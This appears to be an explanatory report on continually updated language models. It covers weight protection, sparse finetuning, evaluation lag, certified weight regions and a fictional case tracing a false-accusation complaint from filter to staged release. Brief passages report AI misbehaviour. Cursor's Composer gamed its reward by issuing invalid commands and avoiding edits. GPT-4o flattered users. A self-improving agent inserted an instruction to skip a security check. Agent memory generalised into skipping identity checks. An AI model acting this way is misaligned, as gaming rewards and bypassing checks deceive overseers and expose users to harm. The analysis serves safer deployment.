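A developer might try to protect refusals by freezing the weights responsible for them or penalising changes to those weights. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested four methods that claim to find such weights. They ran each method with ten different sets of safety examples and measured the overlap, which is the share of all selected weights that the method selected every time. They could not reproduce the results of one method, which looks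 for whole layers. For the others, overlap mostly ranged from 0.28 to 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement. It fell to 0.37 or less after they removed weights that also mattered for harmless requests. This measure is strict, since one unusual set out of ten can lower it a lot. Still, a developer that protected the weights identified with one set of harmful prompts could easily miss weights that matter for others.

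#### Updating a small part of the model

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, swapped part of a model for a million memory slots, only a few of which the model reads for each word. To teach it a fact, they changed only the 500 slots that the fact used most heavily relative to ordinary text. After a model with 1.3 billion weights learned 1,000 trivia facts one after another, its score on other factual questions fell by 11%. The score fell by 89% when they updated all the weights of an ordinary model, and by 71% with LoRA, a common method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones.

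That model had its memory slots from the start. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added them to models after their main training, and also reports minimal forgetting. However, training fewer weights is not enough by itself to prevent forgetting. In one of Marek and colleagues' experiments, LoRA learned less than ordinary fine-tuning and forgot more.

Developers can also combine the methods and update less often. *EVAF* (2026) combines replay, a penalty on weight changes and LoRA, and updates the weights only when new material passes two tests. It typically made three to eight updates in a stream of 210 turns.

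Marek's and Lin's teams measured forgetting with questions about knowledge and reasoning. Their results are good evidence that a model can learn 1,000 facts without forgetting many others, but not that it would still refuse dangerous requests.

### Training on live users

The code editor Cursor already trains its coding model, Composer, on its users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the training cycle. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people using the current checkpoint, a saved state of the model's weights. Software turns their reactions into rewards, and training adjusts all the weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely. Cursor then runs automated tests for regressions and releases the new checkpoint if the results are good. A cycle takes about five hours, so users can get several versions in a day.

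In a comparison with live users, the proportion of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. For its Tab feature, which suggests code as people type, Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect data for the next. A Tab model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

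This kind of training may also cause less forgetting. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that models trained by rewarding their own attempts kept earlier abilities much better than models trained on supplied answers, even when both did about equally well on the new task. The reward-trained models stayed closer to their original behaviour.

A model can learn to earn rewards in ways nobody wanted. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the number of edits was falling and changed the reward.

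User reactions are a poor guide to factual accuracy. A programmer soon finds out whether code runs, but someone who asks for Anna Berg's birth year usually can't tell whether the answer is right. Rewarding answers that users like can also make a model flatter them, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

### Results that arrive ten updates late

Suppose a developer updates the weights once a day and a safety evaluation takes ten days. The evaluators start testing version 0 on day 0. When they finish on day 10, their result is for a version ten updates older than the one users have. If they then start testing version 10, their next result arrives on day 20. Until then, the latest result is for version 0, which is 19 updates old by day 19.

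If a model is updated daily and each evaluation takes ten days, starting a new evaluation every day would keep the results ten updates behind, but the developer would have to pay for ten evaluations running at once. With a new version every five hours, as at Cursor, the model would be updated 48 times during one evaluation. The EU Code of Practice suggests at least 20 business days for evaluating most systemic risks. That is four weeks, or 28 daily updates.

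How much this matters depends on whether the changes go in the same direction. If each update lowers the refusal rate by 0.1 percentage points, ten updates lower it by 1 point. If each update instead raises or lowers the rate by 0.1 points at random, the typical total change after ten updates is $0.1\sqrt{10} \approx 0.3$ points. In either case, comparing one day's version with the next would probably miss a change of 0.1 points.

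### Releasing only evaluated checkpoints

The developer could let training continue in private but release only checkpoints that have passed a full evaluation. The results would then always apply to the version people are using, and users would get periodic updates, as they do with ordinary model releases.

Evaluating each checkpoint before release would delay corrections. If the developer takes a checkpoint every ten days and spends ten days evaluating it, a correction that just misses one checkpoint waits ten days for the next and another ten for the results. That total of about 20 days is within the GDPR's usual one-month limit. If the checkpoints were four weeks apart and each evaluation took four weeks, the wait could reach eight weeks. That is too long for that limit, so the developer would need a temporary filter.

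A failed evaluation also wastes more training than it would under periodic retraining. By the time the developer learns that a checkpoint has become more likely to help with malware, the private model has trained for another ten days from the same faulty weights. The developer may have to go back to the last good checkpoint and repeat the training done since then.

This approach conflicts most with learning from live users. Cursor wants users' feedback on the model it is training, or a nearly identical one. If users have an older checkpoint, training is harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Cursor compromises by testing every checkpoint, but only with tests short enough for a five-hour cycle, which leaves no time for long attacks by experts or trials with human participants.

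### Evaluating the update process

Alternatively, evaluators could approve the developer's update process, much as the FDA approves plans for changing medical devices. They would check the sources of training data, the maximum size of each weight change, the automatic tests and the conditions for rolling back an update. They would then run the process many times and fully evaluate the resulting models.

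Suppose evaluators test 59 updates and all pass. If 5% of updates were bad, 59 in a row would pass only about 4.8% of the time, so the evaluators could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of updates are bad. At one update a day, a rate just below 5% would still allow about 18 bad updates a year. To be equally confident that the rate is below 1%, they would need 299 passes in a row.

The calculation also assumes that the updates are independent and that later ones resemble those in the sample. Under continual learning, each update starts from the weights the previous one produced, and the data changes with users and events. Someone could also deliberately supply misleading feedback.

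The process that updates a model may also change. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that revise themselves, warns that changing an improvement mechanism can invalidate earlier checks. In one experiment it describes, researchers tampered with the test tasks of a system in which one agent rewrites another's instructions. The rewriting agent responded by adding a lasting instruction to skip a security check on web connections. Later generations inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further development on tasks that had not been tampered with.

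Cursor's two repairs show the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Each changed how the company calculates rewards, so an evaluation of the earlier process would not fully cover the new one. Process approval is therefore more promising for a narrow, stable procedure, such as training on dose corrections that staff have checked, than for learning from whatever users do. It can reduce the number of full evaluations, but the developer still needs to test a sample of the resulting model versions.

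### Certifying a region of weights

A mathematical guarantee could in principle replace some of these tests. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) shows how to calculate a region of weights within which a stated property always holds. The developer can then train the model on any data, by any method, as long as the final weights are inside that region.

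The method starts with a trained model and a requirement, such as at least 90% accuracy on an earlier task. It gives each weight a lower and an upper limit, then calculates the worst output any weights within those limits could produce. An optimisation program widens the limits as far as it can while the worst case still meets the requirement. If a later update moves a weight past a limit, the developer resets it to that limit.

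For example, a hate-speech classifier with two weights might label a message hateful when $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ is above zero. If the developer keeps $w_1$ between 0.8 and 1.2 and $w_2$ between $-0.6$ and $-0.4$, a hateful message with $x = (2, 1)$ scores at least $0.8 \times 2 - 0.6 = 1$, so the classifier still labels it correctly after any permitted update. If training would set $w_1$ to 0.5, the developer raises it to 0.8.

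This is consistent with Bakman and colleagues' proof that tests before an update can't guarantee later behaviour. The proof concerns tests of a model's outputs, whereas this method examines the weights and restricts how they may change.

The guarantee concerns average accuracy on a whole population of cases, which the developer can only sample. With 1,000 held-out examples and 95% confidence, the paper's formula requires a safety margin of

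$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/0.05)}{2 \times 1000}} \approx 3.9 \text{ percentage points}$$

To guarantee 90% accuracy, the worst-case accuracy on the sample must be at least 93.9%. The sample must also come from the same kind of cases the model will meet, which is hard to ensure for a chatbot.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues demonstrated the method on very small models. The only network they certified in full had two convolutional layers, which detect patterns in images, and a third layer that classified handwritten digits. In their tests with language models from OpenAI and others, they kept the language model fixed and used it to turn text into numbers. The certificate covered only a single added layer, which used those numbers to detect hate speech or judge whether a review was positive. The calculated bounds become looser as networks get deeper or wider, so the early layers of a large model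 might have almost no room to change.

Even a small model may not be able to learn enough within its certified region. In one digit test, a network restricted to that region averaged only 20% accuracy on the next task. This rose to 73% when the researchers used examples from that task to choose which weights to leave free to change. A developer planning factual corrections could supply such examples because it knows what kind of facts it will correct.

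The method can certify properties that a formula can score on a defined set of cases, and the experiments certified only accuracy on earlier tasks. A developer might extend it to certify how well a classifier still flags known malware requests. It is much harder to write a formula for whether a model will help someone build a weapon, since harmful help can take countless forms and may emerge over a long conversation. The guarantee also covers only average performance, so a model could meet it and still give the one answer a court has banned. For now, certification suits a small filter or classifier used alongside a chatbot better than the chatbot itself.

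### Memory that changes while the weights stay fixed

An agent can learn without training if it saves notes and reads them before later tasks. Chen and colleagues count an agent's memories, tools, skills and workflows, along with its weights, as parts that can change its later behaviour. They report that experience from harmless tasks has made some agents less safe in tests on websites and in physical environments.

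Suppose a customer-service agent skips an identity check because a manager has approved one particular refund. A saved note of that event would be accurate and probably harmless. But if the agent saves the rule "small refunds need no identity check", it may apply that rule to every customer. Its weights are the same, but the earlier test of whether it respects permissions no longer describes its behaviour.

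Such a change should count as an update, because a version includes the instructions and documents a model works with. But by that definition, an agent with a million users would have a million versions, each of which could change after every task, and nobody could evaluate them all. The developer could treat notes that only supply information as ordinary data, and require approval and new tests before a note becomes a standing instruction or gives the agent more freedom to act. It would also need to test the agent with months of accumulated notes, since results from tests with an empty memory may not apply to long-term users.

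### Whether an accuracy duty requires continual learning

No accuracy duty described so far requires a model to keep learning in use. The CNIL accepts periodic retraining under the GDPR, and China's rules set no deadline for further training. The AI Act's accuracy duty applies throughout a high-risk system's lifecycle, but Article 15(4) regulates systems that keep learning without requiring anyone to build them. The draft Annex 22 for drug factories excludes such models from critical applications.

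A release schedule can therefore satisfy these duties if the developer has a quicker remedy for urgent cases. Retrieval can supply an updated drug dose within minutes, faster than daily training, and a filter can block a false accusation until the next release. Continual learning could make a court order harder to obey, because a banned statement might return after any daily update and the developer would have to check for it each time.

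## A correction from complaint to release

A developer that releases new versions on a schedule can block a false statement within days and correct the weights months later. The invented case below follows one complaint through both steps. On Monday, March 1, 2027 (day 0), Marc Delorme, a schoolteacher in Lyon, reports that a popular chatbot calls him a convicted fraudster. The developer also sells access to the model, including to a hospital group that uses it to draft discharge letters. Delorme, the developer, the hospital group and their figures are fictional, but the policies of the companies named are real.

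| Date | Step | Who decides | What the developer records | What would stop the step | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days 0–1 (March 1–2) | Reproduce the answer and find its origin | Complaints team | Prompts, answers, version, retrieved documents | Nobody can reproduce the answer | Delorme sends new examples |
| Day 2 (March 3) | Install a filter | Safety engineer on duty | Filter version and test results | It blocks too many harmless answers | The accusation gets through, or users report missing answers |
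| Day 21 (March 22) | Reply to Delorme | Data protection officer | The reply and the evidence behind it | The filter fails its tests | Delorme or the regulator objects |
| Day 63 (May 3) | Fine-tune on 401 corrections | Training lead | Sources, examples and settings | A fact has no reliable source | The model still gives old answers |
| Days 66–77 (May 6–17) | Classify and test the new version | A reviewer who did not train it | Comparison with the old version, and reasons for the classification | A result outside the preset limits | Cases that newly fail |
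| Days 77–91 (May 17–31) | Release to 5% of users, then 25%, then all | Release manager | Times, number of conversations, results, alerts | A breach of a preset limit | The new version does worse than the old one over the same days |
| Day 161 (August 9) | Switch off the chatbot's filter | Safety engineer and data protection officer | Which versions could still return | The old version could still return | The accusation reappears in routine tests |

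### Finding the error and blocking it

The complaints team asks the model Delorme's question in 20 wordings, ten times each, and 31 of the 200 answers contain the accusation. At that rate, if three people a day ask about him, one of them will see it about every other day. The accusation appears just as often with web search switched off, so it comes from the weights. If it had disappeared with search off, the team would have looked for a faulty document, and the model would not have needed retraining.

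A search of the training data turns up an article about a fraud trial at which Delorme testified. The model has apparently confused Delorme with the defendant. The correction therefore needs training examples about the trial as well as about Delorme, or the model might learn to deny that the defendant was guilty.

The filter is a second model that reads every answer containing Delorme's name and blocks those that accuse him of a crime. The developer can install it in two days because it releases filters through a separate system. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks* (2025) describes such a system for software that blocks attacks on language models. Engineers add each new version of a filter beside the released one, which they never alter. This lets them release urgent fixes without waiting for the product's long quality checks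 and return to the earlier filter immediately.

Quick changes outside the weights can still do damage. In April 2026 Anthropic told its coding tool to keep answers short, after weeks of internal testing had found no problem. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, broader tests then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company withdrew the instruction after four days. Delorme's filter is much narrower than that instruction, but the developer still tries it on a small share of traffic for a few hours to see whether it blocks harmless answers, such as accurate summaries of the trial.

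### The reply on day 21

The GDPR gives the developer until April 1 to reply. The CNIL recommends that the developer show people what it found, with examples of the model's answers. If the developer finds nothing in its tests but can't rule out that the model has memorised something about the person, it should tell them that too.

The developer tells Delorme that the false statement came from the model's weights and that a filter has blocked it since March 3. The developer plans to correct the weights in May and extends the deadline by two months, to June 1, because the correction requires further training. Delorme answers with a question in French slang that gets past the filter. The safety engineer fixes the gap in the filter and adds the question to the permanent tests.

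### Training and testing the new version

The developer holds Delorme's correction until week 10, then includes it with 400 others in a fine-tuning run. On day 66, a reviewer who took no part in the training classifies the update. Because the update adds no tools or abilities, the developer's policy requires only the short fixed tests, followed by a larger evaluation if those go badly.

The new version complies with 62 of 2,000 harmful requests, up from 40 for the old version, so the reviewer stops the release on day 67. The training team adds more examples of refusals and trains again from the old weights. The second attempt complies with 43, which is within the preset limit. This delays the release by ten days.

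Because Delorme's filter could hide a failed correction, the developer switches it off when testing the answers about him. It also freezes the version that passes. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which proposes release rules for agents that modify themselves, points out that a version that changes during its trial is no longer the one that passed the tests. The developer therefore records a hash of the weights, a short code calculated from the file. Any change to the file would change the code.

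### Releasing the version in stages

On day 77 the developer gives the new version to 5% of users and leaves the rest on the old one. Software engineers call this a canary release. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a faulty version that fails 20% of requests. If it receives 5% of the traffic, only 1% of all requests fail. The overall error rate barely changes, so the developer has to measure each version's error rate separately. It should measure both over the same days, since a news story or a holiday can change what people ask.

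The developer also has to decide how long to watch the staged release. Suppose the chatbot receives 10,000 dangerous requests a day and the new version gets 500 of them. If it complied with 3.1%, as the failed first attempt did, the developer would expect about 16 harmful answers a day instead of 10. Chance could easily produce that difference on a single day. Over a week, the developer would expect 108 instead of 70, a difference that chance would be unlikely to produce. But only about one person in the 5% group will ask about Delorme that week, so the staged release can reveal side effects but provides almost no evidence about whether his correction worked.

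*Evidence-Governed Adoption* recommends naming in advance both the result that stops the trial and the person with authority to stop it. Here the release manager has that authority and can use it without convening a meeting. For models with dangerous capabilities, more senior people decide. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

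The logs need to show which version produced each answer. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording the model, instructions, tools and policy in use each time. Without that record, the release manager couldn't tell whether a bad answer came from the new weights or a new filter. Anthropic had that difficulty in spring 2026, when three changes to its coding tool affected different users at different times. Their combined effect looked like a general decline, and at first Anthropic couldn't distinguish the complaints from normal variation. Anthropic took more than a month to reverse the earliest change. Google strongly advises against running two canary releases at once for much the same reason.

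Developers publish some information about their staged releases. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* gives the timetable for the flattering GPT-4o update. After the small trial, the company released it to everyone within two days. When OpenAI saw the problem, it changed the model's instructions on Sunday night as a quick fix and on Monday began a rollback that took about 24 hours. It has since promised to offer an optional early trial of some updates and to treat problems such as deception and invented facts as reasons to block a release. Anthropic has promised gradual releases for changes that might make its coding tool less capable. Neither account gives the share of users at each stage or the result that would stop a release.

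*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) calls staged release standard practice for software, but notes that its use for models whose data keeps changing has received little formal study. A staged release also detects only the problems that the developer measures, as in OpenAI's trial of GPT-4o.

The corrected chatbot reaches all users on day 91, May 31, one day before the extended deadline. The developer publishes a version note with the number of corrected facts, the test results and the known limitations, but not Delorme's name. The CNIL encourages such notes so that people can see how far the developer has met their requests. OpenAI promised in 2025 to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT and explain their known limitations. Notes for business customers can focus more on features. For example, OpenAI's *Changelog* entries for early November 2026 announce a cybersecurity model, two image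 models and outgoing phone calls.

### How long the filter must stay

Suppose that on day 95 the new version starts giving dangerous advice in long conversations, and the release manager restores the old one. The old weights can still generate the accusation that Delorme is a fraudster. If the developer had removed his filter on day 91, the accusation would reappear after the extended deadline had passed.

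Google Cloud has a rule for a similar problem in ordinary software. If a service depends on another service's new feature, its owners should assume that the other service may go back by one release, and wait one more release before relying on the feature. For Delorme, this means keeping the filter until the August version, the second with the correction, has reached everyone on day 161. If that version fails, the developer goes back to the May version, which is also corrected. The August version must also pass the tests about Delorme with the filter off, since later training can bring an old association back.

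Leaving a filter on for five months also prolongs its errors. It is better to attach the filter to the old version, so that it runs only when those weights do. The developer can do this only if it stores the weights and filters together and rehearses the rollback, because someone restoring the weights in a hurry could otherwise forget the filter.

The rollback would also undo the other 400 corrections. Most of them fix errors like a politician's wrong birth year, which may be tolerable for a few days. Perhaps 30 of the restored errors could cause serious harm, and each of those needs its own filter or a document that supplies the current fact. Restoring old weights also can't undo what an agent has already done, such as sending an email or cancelling an order, so the developer has to find and repair those actions separately.

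### A customer that wants to keep the old version

The hospital group uses a pinned version. Before adopting it, doctors spent 200 hours checking 1,200 discharge letters, at ten minutes each, which cost $20,000. The developer releases a new version every ten weeks, so checking each one this way would cost about $100,000 a year. The group never asks the model about Delorme, so it gains nothing from his correction.

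The CNIL nevertheless wants developers to replace earlier versions, if necessary through contracts that require customers to use "a regularly updated version". The hospital has several ways to respond:

- **Move at once.** It gets all 401 corrections but has to pay for the checks now.
- **Accept automatic upgrades.** Microsoft lets customers upgrade when a new default version appears, upgrade when the old one retires, or never upgrade, in which case the service stops working at retirement. An automatic upgrade can be a large change. On March 31, 2026, Microsoft moved standard customers of two GPT-4o versions to GPT-5.1.
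- **Stay until retirement, with Delorme's filter.** The hospital avoids immediate checks, and the developer has to keep running the filter for it.
- **Pay to stay longer.** OpenAI sometimes offers dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date, and Amazon's cloud division allows private arrangements between a customer and the model's developer.

Correcting the pinned version separately is becoming harder. OpenAI will stop accepting new fine-tuning jobs from its remaining self-service customers on January 6, 2027. Amazon doesn't allow new fine-tuning of a model once it has scheduled that model for retirement, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*.

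How long the hospital can keep using its current model depends on the supplier. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, but its schedule gives customers of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 only three, from October 14, 2026 to January 14, 2027. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises 60 days for publicly released models. Microsoft retires models 18 months after launch, allows no extensions, and usually offers the replacement for testing about 90 days before retirement. For models launched since September 7, 2026, AWS's *Model lifecycle* gives either six months or 45 days.

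The developer can also cut these periods short. OpenAI makes an exception for "safety or compliance concerns", and Microsoft reserves the right to retire a model in an emergency. A regulator's order about Delorme could plausibly count as a compliance concern, so the hospital can't treat the published date as a guarantee. A pinned model's behaviour can also change while its version name stays the same. For example, Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's report that an update to the software running Claude Opus 4.1 made some of its answers worse for 56.5 hours in August 2025.

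In practice the customer pays for revalidation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all tell customers to test the replacement, and none of their retirement policies offers to cover the cost. Keeping the old model can also cost extra, because Amazon lets the model's developer raise the price during the last months before retirement. The blog Barking Iguana gives the extended price of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as $6 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. At those rates, a hospital that used 200 million input tokens and 40 million output tokens a month would pay $2,400 a month. That is far less than $20,000, but Amazon guarantees only three months of such access, so the hospital would only be postponing the checks.

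Many customers do not plan for a model's retirement. *When the Model Retires* (2026) studied open-source applications and found that four in five switches from retired models came after the model had stopped responding. The share was higher when the developer had given less notice. A hospital would probably be more careful than the average open-source project, but Microsoft still advises businesses to name an owner for every model in use and keep a tested fallback ready.

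The developer should arguably pay part of the bill, since it makes the correction to meet its own legal duty. But only the hospital knows what a good discharge letter looks like, and the developer would probably recover the money through higher prices. The developer could instead reduce the cost by offering both versions side by side for 90 days. The hospital could then run its 1,200 stored cases through each version and use software to compare the diagnoses and drugs. If these match in 85% of the letters, doctors need to read only the other 180, which takes 30 hours, and a sample of the matches. The hospital should keep its test cases on its own computers, because suppliers retire testing tools as well. OpenAI, for example, scheduled its evaluation dashboard for shutdown on November 30, 2026.

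The most reasonable compromise is to let the hospital stay on the old version until a fixed date, with the filter in place and a contract that forbids removing it. If the developer announces retirement on May 31 with six months' notice, the hospital's filter runs until November 30, long after the chatbot's filter is gone. Updating twice a year can still count as "regularly". However, the developer's position weakens over time, because the CNIL accepts filters when retraining is disproportionate, and it is harder to argue that retraining is disproportionate once a corrected version exists.

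### Incentives to delay corrections or test too little

Suppose a filter costs the developer $2,000, while testing and releasing new weights costs $400,000. For Delorme alone, the filter is 200 times cheaper. But a developer that always chose the filter could end up with 5,000 filters on a model that still made every original error. If each filter wrongly blocked one answer in a million, together they would wrongly block about 0.5% of all answers.

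A tight deadline creates the opposite problem. If a court had ordered the developer to correct the weights by day 70, the developer would have had a strong reason to release its first attempt, which complied with 62 harmful requests. The court would notice a missed deadline, but probably nobody outside the company would notice slightly weaker refusals. The developer might even prefer to run fewer tests, because a bad result could require a full evaluation.

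Competition adds to the pressure. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a clause in OpenAI's safety framework that lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That clause concerns severe risks, but a company that fears losing customers is also less willing to accept a ten-day delay over refusals.

Batching spreads the $400,000 over 401 corrections, which comes to about $1,000 each, half the price of a filter. But with a training run every ten weeks, the average correction waits five weeks before training begins. Google recommends small releases because they are easier to reverse. In a batch, one bad group of examples can hold up all 401 corrections. The developer can limit this risk by keeping the examples in labelled groups, so that it can drop a suspect group and train again.

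Agreeing on a test suite in advance with an auditor or regulator is a better safeguard against too little testing. The developer can't quietly drop the refusal tests when a deadline approaches, and the auditor can see whether it ran them. This helps only if the deadline leaves enough time to run the tests. A regulator could allow that time by accepting a working filter as the immediate remedy and setting a separate deadline for correcting the weights.

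A separate track for urgent fixes protects people like Delorme soonest, since it gave him a filter on day 2. But it doesn't make the developer correct the weights afterwards, and on its own it would produce the 5,000 filters. It would help if each filter expired after two scheduled releases unless a named person renewed it and recorded why the weights still produced the false statement.

The three remedies work best together, with an urgent track for the filter, a batch for the weights and an agreed suite for the batch. The filter's expiry date links them, because it prompts someone to check whether the correction reached the model. For someone like Holmen, whose false story seems to have had no source to correct, it may not yet be possible to correct the model itself, and the developer would have to renew the filter each time it expired.
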